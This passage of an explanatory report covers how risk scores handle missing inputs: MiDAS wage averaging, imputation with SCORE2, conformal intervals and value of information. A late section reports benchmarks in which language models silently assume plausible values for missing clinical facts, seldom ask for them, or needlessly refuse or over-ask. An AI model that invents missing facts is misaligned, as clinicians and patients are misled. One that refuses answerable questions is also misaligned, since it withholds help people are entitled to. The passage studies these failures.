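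The agency later reviewed about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but staff had also handled. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the results for the first 14,454. The agency reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%, and 72% of the reversed findings had relied on averaged wages. That is about 4,900 cases, or a third of the 14,454. The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed such a case unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. A reversal therefore shows that the evidence was inadequate but doesn't prove that the person was innocent.

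These cases are the closest thing to a real-world test of whether staff notice when an average has been used. Employees had some part in every case, yet thousands of findings based on averaged wages were still issued. The figures don't show whether the employees missed the averaging or knew about it and thought it acceptable.

The people accused of fraud often knew even less. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the state's auditor found in 2016 that the agency needed to explain its accusations better. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported that the auditor also found that inadequate notices in 2014 had left people unable to appeal in time.

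In one case described by Northern Express (2025), the claimant had averaged her income herself. Her part-time job paid every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer had reported what she earned in each week, and the figures didn't match. MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud without any human review. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

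## How can a score show the uncertainty that comes from missing inputs?

The simplest way to show that a score is missing an input is to name that input next to the score. A fuller report also includes an estimate of how far the score could move, but this requires more data and stronger assumptions. The estimate matters most when the score is near the decision threshold.

### Naming the missing inputs

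To list the missing inputs, the software has to mark each blank when it copies the patient's record and keep those marks until it displays the score. This requires no statistics or assumptions about the missing values, but the record must distinguish "no" from "nobody asked", and many diagnosis codes don't.

A list of missing inputs should include only those that the tool uses. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) used the records of 34,912 hospital patients with COVID-19. C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, was missing for 68% of them, and lactate for 44%. All three of their models used lactate and none used C-reactive protein, so a warning about missing C-reactive protein would only distract a doctor.

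Developers can also put the most influential inputs first. They can work out the order once, from the formula and the spread of each input. A count such as "1 of 10 inputs missing" does not show whether the missing input is trivial or could change the decision.

### The lowest and highest possible scores

Another approach is to calculate the score twice, first with every blank at its most favourable value and then at its least favourable. On a points form, anyone can do this by hand. Suppose a man has 5 points on the STABLE-2007, the 13-item tool for sexual reoffending, and two items are unrated. Each unrated item is worth up to 2 points, so his complete total must be between 5 and 9. That whole range is in the moderate band, so the officer can report the band without knowing the two answers. If the man had 10 points, his total could be anything from 10 to 14, which could put him in either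 the moderate or the high band.

Unlike the fuller methods below, these limits hold no matter why an item was left blank, even if officers skipped it because they suspected the answer.

But the limits quickly become too wide to use. The woman from earlier has a heart-risk score of 8% with an average cholesterol value filled in, and each standard deviation of cholesterol adds 0.5 to the formula's sum. If the software allows values up to three standard deviations from the average, her score could be anywhere from 1.9% to 28%. With four such inputs missing, the limits are 0.02% and 97%. Hardly anyone has the worst possible value on all four. If the four inputs are unrelated to each other, 95% of people like her would score between 1.2% and 38% if all their inputs were known.

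The calculation is also harder for some formulas. If risk is lowest in the middle of an input's range, or if one input changes the effect of another, the highest and lowest possible scores may not come from values at the ends of each input's range. The software then has to search through combinations of values to find them.

### A distribution of possible scores

The software can use multiple imputation to fill the gaps with a few hundred sets of plausible values, and keep all the resulting scores instead of reporting only their average.

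*Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators* (Mühlemann, Stange and colleagues, 2025) tested this on SCORE2, a European calculator of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. SCORE2 uses age, smoking, diabetes, systolic blood pressure, total cholesterol and HDL cholesterol. The researchers imagined a woman who knows her age, weight and height and whether she smokes or has diabetes, but has not had her blood pressure or cholesterol measured. They estimated the missing values from the records of 359 women aged 40 to 69 at a hospital in Bern.

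One of their invented patients is a 60-year-old smoker with a body mass index of 23.

| Values used | Systolic blood pressure | Total cholesterol | HDL cholesterol | SCORE2 risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | 150 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 11.2% |
| Average of all the women | 124 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 8.2% |
| Average for her age and body mass index | 126 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 8.5% |

Both averages give too low a risk, mainly because her blood pressure is unusually high for her age and weight. The team then drew 500 sets of plausible values and calculated a risk from each. The distribution included 11.2%, but only fairly extreme draws came close to it. About 95% of the draws gave a risk above 5%, the level the team counted as high.

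They made the draws in two ways. The first used MICE, a standard form of multiple imputation that fills in each missing input in turn by regressing it on the others and adding random variation. The second used a joint model of all the inputs. They converted each input to a scale on which it follows a bell curve, estimated the correlations, drew values for the missing inputs given the known ones, and converted those values back. This assumes that correlations on the new scale capture how the inputs are related. They chose the joint model for convenience, but more complex models did not do noticeably better.

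More tailored averages aren't enough, as a second invented patient shows. She is 65, doesn't smoke and has a body mass index of 37. Her risk is 4.3% with complete inputs and 4.0% with the plain averages. Women of her age and weight typically have a blood pressure of about 138, but hers is 110, so the tailored averages give 5.3%, which wrongly puts her above the 5% threshold. A method that gives better estimates for most people can still give a worse one for a particular patient, and the reader can't tell from a single number when this has happened.

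### How well did the distributions do?

To compare the methods, Mühlemann and colleagues took each of the 359 women in turn, hid some of her measurements and predicted her SCORE2 risk using the records of the other 358. They scored the predictions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the true value:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

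Here y is the woman's complete-input score, and F(x) is the predicted probability that it is x or lower. The term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 when x is below y and 1 otherwise, as F(x) would be for a perfect prediction. A lower result is better, and 0 is perfect.

If the prediction is a single number, the CRPS is its distance from the truth. For example, when the truth is 11% and the prediction is 9%, the CRPS is 2. With the same truth, if the prediction is an even chance of 7% or 11%, F(x) is 0.5 between those values, where it should be 0, so the CRPS is 0.5² × 4, or 1. The second prediction has the same average as the first, but its CRPS is better because half of its probability is on the true value.

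The table shows the average CRPS, in percentage points of risk.

| Method | Total cholesterol missing | Both cholesterol values missing | Cholesterol and blood pressure missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averages | 0.145 | 0.395 | 0.547 |
| Averages given age and body mass index | 0.142 | 0.355 | 0.483 |
| MICE, average of the risks | 0.153 | 0.383 | 0.526 |
| Joint model, whole distribution | 0.100 | 0.256 | 0.352 |
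| MICE, whole distribution | 0.101 | 0.257 | 0.346 |

When all three measurements were missing, filling the gaps with plain averages gave risk estimates that were off by about half a percentage point on average, compared with an average risk of 2.1% among the women. The best method cut the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error in a predicted range of risks, to 0.346.

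Most of that improvement comes from reporting the spread, not from guessing better. Tailoring the averages to age and body mass index lowered the CRPS from 0.547 to 0.483. Keeping the whole distribution from the same kind of model lowered it by another 27%, to 0.352. If a distribution is correct and follows a bell curve, its CRPS should in theory be about 29% lower than that of its midpoint alone. So the spreads were probably about right, at least on average.

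Body mass index also proved useful, even though SCORE2 doesn't use it. Without it, the best CRPS with all three measurements missing was 0.385.

The benefit is clearer when identifying women at high risk. Of the 359 women, 26 scored above 5% when all inputs were known. When all three measurements were missing, the team could use the distributions to flag any woman whose chance of scoring above 5% reached a threshold they chose.

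| Method | High-risk women found (of 26) | Other women flagged (of 333) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averages | 10 | 0 |
| Averages given age and body mass index | 13 | 4 |
| MICE, average of the risks | 14 | 2 |
| MICE, chance above 5% is at least 30% | 16 | 9 |
| MICE, chance is at least 10% | 22 | 15 |
| MICE, chance is at least 5% | 25 | 25 |
| MICE, chance is at least 1% | 26 | 56 |

Plain averages missed 16 of the 26. The best of the other rows depends on what happens to the women who are flagged. Here the next step is only a blood test, so the team favoured a low level.

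The study compared each method's results with the number SCORE2 would have produced. It didn't follow the women to see who developed heart disease, so it can't show whether any of these methods predicts disease better. The women had complete records, and the researchers hid the same measurements for everyone. In ordinary practice, values drawn from tested women may be wrong for untested ones. Mühlemann and colleagues present the method as a first indication of risk, not a replacement for the full calculation.

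### The chance of crossing the threshold

Once the software has a distribution, the chance of crossing a threshold is the share of draws on the far side of it. For the woman whose score is 8%, the chance of crossing a 10% threshold is 31%. This number is more useful to a doctor than the whole distribution because it shows whether the missing input could change what the doctor does.

The 31% figure is also easy to misread as the woman's risk of heart disease. It is the chance that her complete score would be 10% or more. Whether to treat her today depends on her average risk, which is 8.8%, and not on the 31%.

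Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, recommend the same calculation for another kind of uncertainty, which arises because developers build a formula from a limited number of patients. A different sample would have given different weights. The CRASH calculator for head injuries already shows this uncertainty. For one invented 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval of 47.7% to 69.3%.

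Taking this uncertainty into account can also change the risk estimate itself. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The formula gives 5.1%, but the average over its plausible versions is 4.7%, so based on the better estimate he would not choose a biopsy.

An interval like the one from CRASH doesn't cover the uncertainty from a filled-in blank. To include both kinds of uncertainty, the software could pair each draw of the missing inputs with a different version of the formula, refitted to a random resample of the development data. Riley and colleagues want developers to release the information this requires, which most don't currently do. Pate and colleagues recommend that developers routinely quantify the effect of incomplete evidence, because ordinary confidence intervals leave it out.

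### Intervals checked against real outcomes

All these distributions are only as good as the model that generates the draws. Conformal prediction measures how wrong the predictions were for people whose outcomes are known, so it doesn't rely on that model.

Suppose a hospital predicts how many days patients will stay. Its analysts build the model on one group of patients and set aside another, the calibration group. They predict each calibration patient's stay, record the size of the error and sort the errors from smallest to largest. With n calibration patients and a target of 90%, they take the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. If there are 99 patients and the 90th error is six days, every new patient gets an interval of six days either side of the prediction.

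The interval will contain the true stay at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is. This requires only that new patients and calibration patients are "exchangeable", which roughly means that they come from the same population in no particular order. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) proved that the guarantee still holds when some inputs are missing and analysts fill them in, for almost any method of filling them in and whatever the reason they are missing.

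But the guarantee is an average over all patients. If 80% of patients have complete records and their intervals are right 95% of the time, the intervals for the other 20% need to be right only 70% of the time to reach 90% overall (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90).

People with blanks are the likely losers because their outcomes are harder to predict. Zaffran and colleagues worked out the narrowest valid interval for a simple model in which the outcome is a weighted sum of bell-curve inputs plus noise. If one input is missing, the width of a 90% interval is

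2 × 1.645 × √(b²v + σ²)

where b is the weight of the missing input, v is the variance it still has once the other inputs are known, and σ² is the variance of the noise. With everything known and σ² = 1, the width is 3.3. If an input with b = 2 and v = 1 is missing, it has to be 7.4. An interval of width 3.3 would be right for only 54% of the people missing that input.

In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) simulated data with ten inputs, each missing half the time. After they filled in the missing values, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 90.6% of the time overall, but only 61.8% of the time for the worst combination of missing inputs.

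### Making intervals work for people with blanks

Calibrating separately for each combination of missing inputs works only if enough patients share each combination. Ten inputs have 1,023 combinations with at least one blank, and *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) points out that very few people may have any particular one. With eight or fewer calibration patients, the 90% rule requires an error larger than any on the list, so the interval becomes infinite.

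Zaffran and colleagues avoid this problem by deleting data from other people's records. Suppose a patient has no cholesterol or blood pressure reading. The analysts leave out any calibration patient who lacks an input she does have, such as smoking status. They delete cholesterol and blood pressure from the remaining records, fill in the blanks, make the predictions and measure the errors. Her interval is then based on people with exactly the same inputs missing.

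A second version keeps those people and so works with smaller datasets, but its intervals tend to be too wide. Both versions are guaranteed to work only if values are missing completely at random and, once the inputs are known, knowing which values were missing doesn't help predict the outcome.

The team tested both on 28,855 French trauma patients, predicting the level of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. For each combination of missing inputs they examined, the new intervals were closer to the 90% target than ordinary ones, and narrower on average. But the comparison left out seven combinations with 200 or fewer patients, where accurate intervals would have been hardest to produce.

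Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* that if a method guarantees 90% coverage for every combination of missing inputs without further assumptions about the data, its intervals for rare combinations will usually be too wide to be useful. Assuming only that values are missing at random doesn't help.

Fan and colleagues' 2025 method allows for values that are missing for other reasons. It fills in the calibration records, deletes from them whatever the new patient is missing, and then gives more weight to the records that most resemble those of people who really have the same blanks. In their simulation, the deletion raised the lowest success rate from 61.8% to about 89%, and the weighting added roughly one more percentage point. The guarantee covers any reason for missingness, but only if the weights are correct, and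 in practice analysts have to estimate them.

The same four researchers dropped the filling-in step in *Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026). They used decision trees that accept blanks, and let the width of the interval depend on which inputs were missing. This gives an exact guarantee for everyone missing a given input, such as cholesterol. Another version extends the exact guarantee to each combination of missing inputs that occurs in the calibration data. The guarantee is approximate for all other combinations. On intensive care records with 300 inputs, the method gave the narrowest usable intervals, and its average shortfall from 90% was under half a percentage point. The combinations that fell below 85% had hardly ever appeared among the calibration patients.

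Conformal prediction is less helpful for most risk scores, because they predict whether something will happen rather than an amount. For a patient in intensive care, it gives a set of outcomes that may contain "survives", "dies", both or occasionally neither. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* calibrated these sets separately for patients with and without a chosen measurement. Compared with calibrating everyone together, this brought the success rate for the worse-served group closer to the target by a median of 1.9 percentage points. Grouping patients by predicted risk did even better in five of the six comparisons. When the researchers checked hospitals one at a time, the gain shrank for all three models and became a slight loss for one. In the pooled figures, success rates that were too high at some hospitals had offset rates that were too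 low at others.

For a risk score, it may make more sense to apply the method to the score calculated from complete inputs. Developers could take patients with complete records, hide their cholesterol, and measure how far the filled-in scores were from the complete ones. The resulting interval would show the doctor how far the score might move. It would be reliable only if tested and untested patients are alike. Conformal methods have seen limited use in clinical risk models built on tables of patient data, according to *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026).

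### When to give no score

Some tools, such as the ODARA, give no result once too many inputs are missing. That rule treats every missing input as equally important. A better rule would let the software withhold the score or the risk category whenever the range of possible scores is too wide to support a decision, however many inputs are missing. Riley and colleagues think a very uncertain estimate can justify a doctor and patient in not using a model at all. Their example is a heart attack model built on only 500 patients, which put one person's risk of dying within 30 days at 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%.

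Withholding scores also has a drawback for the people with the most missing inputs. In the invented districts of Eastfield and Westfield, a rule against scoring anyone without the blood test would leave 100 patients without a score in one and 400 in the other. Those patients would be better off only if someone then got the test done or assessed them another way.

### Do people misread ranges?

A common objection to showing this uncertainty is that people need one number. A doctor has to treat or not treat, and a patient who hears "30%" already has to grasp that nobody knows whether he will be one of the 30 in 100. A range around the 30% adds a second kind of uncertainty. Critics also worry that it could make patients anxious or less likely to trust their doctor. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids advises caution for such reasons, according to Riley and colleagues.

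The best evidence on how showing uncertainty affects trust comes from news statistics. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues gave 1,122 people a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the figure (1,484,000). Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or were told in words that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

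| What people read | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal caveat | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The numerical range made the number seem less certain without significantly lowering trust in the number or its source. The verbal caveat lowered trust in both, although in a second experiment it lowered trust only in the number. A warning such as "some values estimated" could therefore lower trust more than a numerical range would, while giving the reader less information.

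In the second experiment, some people saw a range half as wide and others one twice as wide, but the width made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. If doctors read risk scores in the same way, they might react similarly to "7% to 9%" and "3% to 19%". Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people had no context for judging whether a range was wide. A risk score often has a decision threshold that can provide this context, and giving the chance of crossing it shows how the width matters for the decision.

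Reactions also vary between readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews studies in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In focus groups about breast screening, a confidence interval confused less-educated women and lowered their trust, while better-educated women generally wanted patients to see it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* found that responses differ between countries as well.

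These findings support choosing who sees a range, but they are a weak argument for hiding it from everyone. The reader of a risk score is often a doctor or probation officer, who can use a range without passing it on to the person being scored. Riley and colleagues similarly want every model to quantify its uncertainty, but don't want doctors to present it to patients by default. Members of the patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know about the uncertainty. One, whose family had been told of a "70% chance of survival", wrote that knowing how uncertain the figure was might have changed the treatment.

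The need for one number is also compatible with showing a range, because a report can give the average of the distribution as well.

### A report for one patient

The table shows what a doctor might see for the woman with no cholesterol result, using the figures worked out earlier.

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Ten-year risk | 8.8%. About 9 in 100 women with the same known risk factors will develop cardiovascular disease. |
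| Missing | Cholesterol (no result on record). |
| Method | Averaged over the cholesterol levels of tested women with the same known risk factors. |
| With a cholesterol result | The score would probably be between 3% and 19% (95 in 100 such women). |
| Treatment threshold of 10% | Currently below. A result would put about 31 in 100 such women at 10% or more. |
| Not included | Uncertainty in the formula itself, and any difference between tested and untested women. |

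The single number comes first because a doctor may have time to read only one line. It is 8.8%, not the 8% that the calculator gives when it fills in average cholesterol. The display names the missing input and gives the uncertainty in figures instead of a general caution. The fifth line says "a result would put" so that readers are less likely to mistake 31 in 100 for the woman's risk of disease. A patient might need to hear only the first line and that a blood test could change it.

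The software should save all six lines in the notes, not just the risk. When a patient has no missing inputs, it should print "Missing: none". Otherwise a doctor couldn't tell whether the record was complete or the software doesn't check for blanks.

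## When is it better to obtain the missing answer?

The woman with no cholesterol result has an average risk of 8.8%, and a blood test has a 31% chance of putting her above the treatment threshold of 10%. Her doctor can leave her untreated or order the test before deciding. The value of information is the average improvement in the outcome from deciding with the answer instead of without it. A missing input is worth collecting if that improvement outweighs the downsides of getting it, including any harm from waiting.

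### What a cholesterol test is worth

Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart disease cases, each case costs £20,000 in care and suffering, and ten years on the drug costs £500 in money and side effects. These figures are invented. For a patient with a complete-input risk of R, the gain from treatment is

G(R) = ¼ × R × £20,000 − £500

which is zero at a risk of 10%. At 8.8% the drug would lose £60, so without the test the doctor doesn't prescribe it.

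With the test, the doctor prescribes the drug only if the new score is at least 10%. Women like her who reach that level have an average risk of 13.6%, so treating one of them gains £180. The chance of such a result is 31%, which makes the test worth about £56. If it costs £10, the doctor should order it. In general,

value of information = E[max(G(R), 0)] − max(E[G(R)], 0)

The first term is the average gain when the doctor decides after seeing the result, and the second is the gain when she decides beforehand.

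The test's value depends heavily on how much the missing input affects the score. Here, each standard deviation of cholesterol adds 0.5 to the formula's sum. If it added only 0.1, the test would be worth about 10p. If it added 1.0, her average risk would be 11%, so the doctor should treat her even without a test. The test would still be worth about £150, because 60% of such women would turn out to be below the threshold and could avoid the drug.

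A missing answer is worth obtaining only if it could change the decision, however uncertain the score is. It also depends on how long the decision can wait. A few days' wait for a blood test hardly affects a ten-year risk, but a patient bleeding in a trauma centre may not be able to wait an hour. In court, delay harms a defendant who is kept in custody while staff look for another state's records.

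### Ranking a whole patient list

Filling gaps with default values is most justified when a general practice has thousands of patients and too few nurses to measure them all at once. The practice can calculate a provisional score for everyone from its existing records and invite the people with the highest scores first. A mistake then usually leads to one unnecessary appointment.

*The Sandwell Project* (Marshall, Westerby and colleagues, 2008) tried this in six practices in a deprived part of the English Midlands. Its default values were the average blood pressure and cholesterol of people of the same age and sex with similar conditions, taken from a national health survey. In an earlier test on 4,834 survey participants, measuring only the top-ranked tenth would have found 59% of those at high risk, if their smoking status and one blood pressure reading were already known. Ranking people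 by age alone would have found 43%. In that test, "high risk" meant a high score on the full equation, not later disease, and all the participants had complete measurements.

In Sandwell, the ranking identified 1,091 untreated patients with an estimated risk above 20%, of whom 1,061 were suitable for assessment. In four practices, a nurse wrote to these patients and assessed those who came. The other two practices received only a list of names.

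| | Nurse invited patients | List only |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable patients | 598 | 463 |
| Fully assessed | 61.9% | 27.9% |
| Qualified for at least one drug | 49.7% | 21.6% |
| Started at least one drug | 40.6% | 12.7% |

Part of the difference may come from the practices themselves, since they were not randomly assigned and the two with only a list were larger. Marshall, Caley and colleagues (2012), in *Mixed methods evaluation of targeted case finding for cardiovascular disease prevention*, acknowledged that the pilot was not a robust evaluation and planned a randomised trial.

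A test is worth £56 only if someone acts on the result. In the pilot, 116 of the 1,091 patients were still untreated even though they already had enough measurements on record for a doctor to calculate their risk.

Simple default values seem adequate for this kind of ranking. Dalton, Bottle and colleagues (2011) compared defaults from a national survey with multiple imputation in 70 London practices. The defaults put 11.7% of men and 3.4% of women above a 20% risk, against 10.3% and 3.0% with multiple imputation. Agreement on who was at high risk was 0.91 for men and 0.90 for women on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers concluded that targeted screening doesn't require multiple imputation. But they compared two methods of estimating missing values with each other, and both could be wrong in the same direction about people whom doctors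 never test.

For most of the people flagged in an American programme, a cholesterol test was unlikely to move them below the 10% risk threshold. Physician's Weekly reports that 108,515 patients in 219 small practices had no cholesterol result. Imputing it from their other risk factors put 43,205 of them at a risk of 10% or more. Assuming that everyone's cholesterol was good still put 40,565 at that level.

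### Provisional and final scores

Some errors are acceptable in a score that leads to a blood test but not in one that leads directly to treatment or detention. In Sandwell, 397 of the 499 patients who had a full assessment qualified for a drug, so roughly one in five apparently didn't need any. If the practices had prescribed straight from the ranked list, they would have given these patients drugs that the local rules didn't recommend.

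A provisional score that is too low is harder to catch than one that is too high, because the patient isn't invited for the measurements that would reveal the mistake. The threshold for inviting people should therefore be lower than the threshold for treating them, particularly when the test is cheap.

A provisional score can also become final by accident if someone saves it in the record without marking it as provisional. NICE's *Cardiovascular disease prevention* indicator, which counts patients with a recorded risk score, warns that estimates will be less accurate where records are poor, especially for vulnerable and underserved groups. It advises against "batch coding" without clinical judgement. This presumably means entering estimated scores in bulk, which could let a practice meet its target without measuring any patients.

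The same distinction applies outside medicine. Robodebt treated a mismatch with tax records as a debt rather than a reason to check the file. A court could use an incomplete risk score to decide which records to look for first, but it has much less reason to detain someone on that score when a phone call to another court would supply the missing information. If the decision can't wait, the court can label the score provisional and set a date to recalculate it.

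### Choosing the next question for each person

When several inputs are missing, the most useful one to collect first may differ from person to person. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) reviews methods that collect inputs one at a time for each person and weigh accuracy against cost.

A common rule picks the input with the largest expected information gain per unit of cost. Information gain is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the entropy in bits is

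H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose a patient's risk is 20%, and two inputs are missing. Each has an even chance of a good or a bad result.

| Missing input | Cost | Risk after good result | Risk after bad result | Information gain | Gain per pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about family history | £5 | 10% | 30% | 0.047 bits | 0.0094 |
| Blood test | £20 | 5% | 35% | 0.112 bits | 0.0056 |

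The information gain rule picks the family history question. But if treatment starts at a risk of 32%, neither answer to that question can change what the doctor does, while a bad blood test result can. Information gain measures how much an answer improves the prediction, not how much it improves the decision. A tool with a fixed threshold should rank its questions by the value of information instead.

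The rule also looks only one step ahead. A defendant's past address may not help predict his risk, but it may show staff which state's records to search. In *AFABench*, Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a similar artificial dataset, in which one input shows which block of other inputs is informative. They proved that, with five blocks and no noise, the one-step rule needs an average of 8.9 inputs per case to always be right, while the best strategy needs 3.25.

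The simple rule rarely did so badly on real data. When Schütz and colleagues compared methods on a range of datasets, one-step methods were often among the best, and several that used reinforcement learning to plan ahead were unstable. With a fixed number of inputs per person, asking everyone for the same inputs was among the best approaches for diagnosing diabetes and predicting deaths in intensive care, but choosing inputs person by person helped substantially on a clinical trial dataset. For some tools, a short list of required questions may be enough. These methods also assume complete training records, which few risk tools have.

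### Models that seldom need the missing input

Developers can also design a model to avoid inputs that are often missing. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, add a penalty during training, so that the algorithm minimises

prediction error + α × ρ

where ρ is the share of people for whom the model uses at least one missing value, and α sets how much that matters.

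One example is a decision tree for diagnosing cognitive impairment. An ordinary tree starts with the size of the hippocampus on a brain scan, a measurement that is missing for 77% of patients. The penalised tree starts with a short cognitive test and uses the scan only for patients who score badly, all of whom have had one. It never uses a missing value, and its AUC is 0.73, against 0.74 for the ordinary tree.

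The table shows some of their results on other data.

| Prediction | Model | AUC, ordinary | Used a missing value | AUC, with penalty | Used a missing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of diagnosis in suspected dementia | Random forest | 0.75 | 66% | 0.78 | 3% |
| High blood pressure | Random forest | 0.82 | 100% | 0.84 | 0.2% |
| Credit risk | Linear formula | 0.79 | 75% | 0.76 | 6% |

Among the models with at least 95% of the best AUC, the team chose the one that used missing values least, accepting in advance some loss of accuracy. The loss was clearest for credit risk.

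MINTY, an earlier model that Stempfle and Johansson published in 2024, uses rules whose conditions are joined by "or". A rule such as "high blood pressure or takes blood pressure tablets" is true for a patient on tablets even if nobody has measured her blood pressure. In the 2025 comparison, MINTY used a missing value for 1.3% of the dementia patients and 23% of the credit applicants, with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.77.

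This approach works when inputs are missing in a predictable pattern, or when one input can replace another. If values are missing purely by chance, a model can avoid the gaps only by leaving out useful inputs. The penalised tree also depends on doctors continuing to scan everyone who does badly on the cognitive test. At a hospital with no scanner, the tree would need the missing scan result for exactly the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

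### Do language models ask or assume?

Developers now use large language models to calculate risk scores from doctors' notes, which often omit some of the inputs. A model can ask for a missing fact, decline to give a result or assume a value. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 16 clinical scores, using only scores that each model could explain correctly. The models could answer that the patient met the criterion, that the patient didn't meet it, or that they couldn't determine which.

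The models were almost always right when they had complete information. When missing items could change the result, the models recognised this in only 11–64% of cases. A prompt that told them to reason step by step and admit uncertainty raised the range to 43–86%, but it made some models refuse to answer when the known items were already enough to determine the result. Of 125 errors under step-by-step prompting, 102 came from assuming a plausible value for a missing item. This is much the same mistake as mean imputation, except that the assumed value can change from one run to the next.

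Those models had no chance to ask questions. In *PSEBench*, Han, Young and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models written accounts of hospital incidents and had them decide whether Minnesota's rules required the hospital to report each incident. In 1,362 cases the account lacked a deciding fact, which the model could obtain by asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked nothing in 9.4% of these cases and GPT-5.5 in 16.0%. Three models with specialist medical training asked nothing in about 99% or more. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) likewise found that medical training did not necessarily make models better at questioning patients.

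Models can also request too much information. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models the same 200 partial descriptions of artificial patients. The models could diagnose, request one more fact or refer the case to a doctor, and they did not all make the same choice in 137 of the 200 cases. Even when given every available fact, Qwen 3.8 27B requested more in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

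Results also depend on who judges the responses. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and checked whether four models responded with suitable caution. Of 50 sampled responses, AI judges approved 66% to 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The deletions were crude, and 14 of the 33 shortened messages used for that sample could still be answered.

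In the most relevant test for risk scores, Vera Zúñiga (*Unknown is not normal*, 2026) had a language model read the notes and mark each input as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then calculated the lowest and highest possible scores and asked only about inputs that could change the risk category. One of the six scores tested was HEART, for chest pain, on which 0 to 3 points is low risk and 4 to 6 is moderate. Troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is worth up to 2 points. If only the troponin result is unknown and the other inputs total 2 points, the score could be anything from 2 to 4, so the code asks for the result. If they total 0, the score is low risk whatever the troponin result, so the code doesn't ask.

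The table compares four approaches on 1,200 invented emergency cases with a simulated doctor who answered correctly.

| Approach | Correct category | Questions per case | Questions that couldn't matter | Category too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every missing input | 99.4% | 1.78 | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 decides what to ask | 99.6% | 0.99 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Code decides what to ask | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0% | 0.1% |
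| Treat missing inputs as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 0% | 8.5% |

The largest difference is between asking for the missing answer and assuming one. Opus 5.5 did about as well as the code when the simulated doctor's answers were reliable. When the doctor was sometimes wrong or unable to answer, Opus 5.5 fell to 83.5% and the code to 87.0%. Under those conditions, Opus 5.5 also gave a result too early in 2.7% of cases, which the code never did. On messy notes, Opus 5.5 was slightly more accurate because the code relied on a smaller model to read them.

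The cases were artificial, and Vera Zúñiga deliberately made half of them impossible to settle without a further answer. But information was also often missing from a set of 584 published reports of real patients. Only 52% contained enough to determine the risk category, and for the HEART score only 13% did. Treating missing inputs as normal gave the right category for 69% of the reports. Doctors don't write case reports with a risk score in mind, so ordinary emergency notes may contain more of the inputs.

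## What do reporting standards and laws require?

Research standards require only a general explanation of how a model handles missing data, which developers can give once, in a paper or manual. They don't require the software to tell a doctor each time a patient's score uses an average in place of a missing value, such as cholesterol. A few legal texts come closer to requiring these individual warnings, but mostly by implication.

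### Checklists for researchers

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for researchers who publish prediction models in health care. Item 11 begins "Describe how missing data were handled", and item 20b covers the amount of missing data. Both items concern the records that the researchers studied.

Under item 27a, developers should describe how users should assess and handle "poor quality or unavailable input data" when scoring future patients. The developers of a heart-risk calculator could comply by writing that the software replaces a missing blood pressure with the average for the patient's age and sex. The calculator would not have to show on screen that it had done so. Developers who wrote that the software counts every blank as zero would also comply, because the checklist covers what developers report, not which methods they choose.

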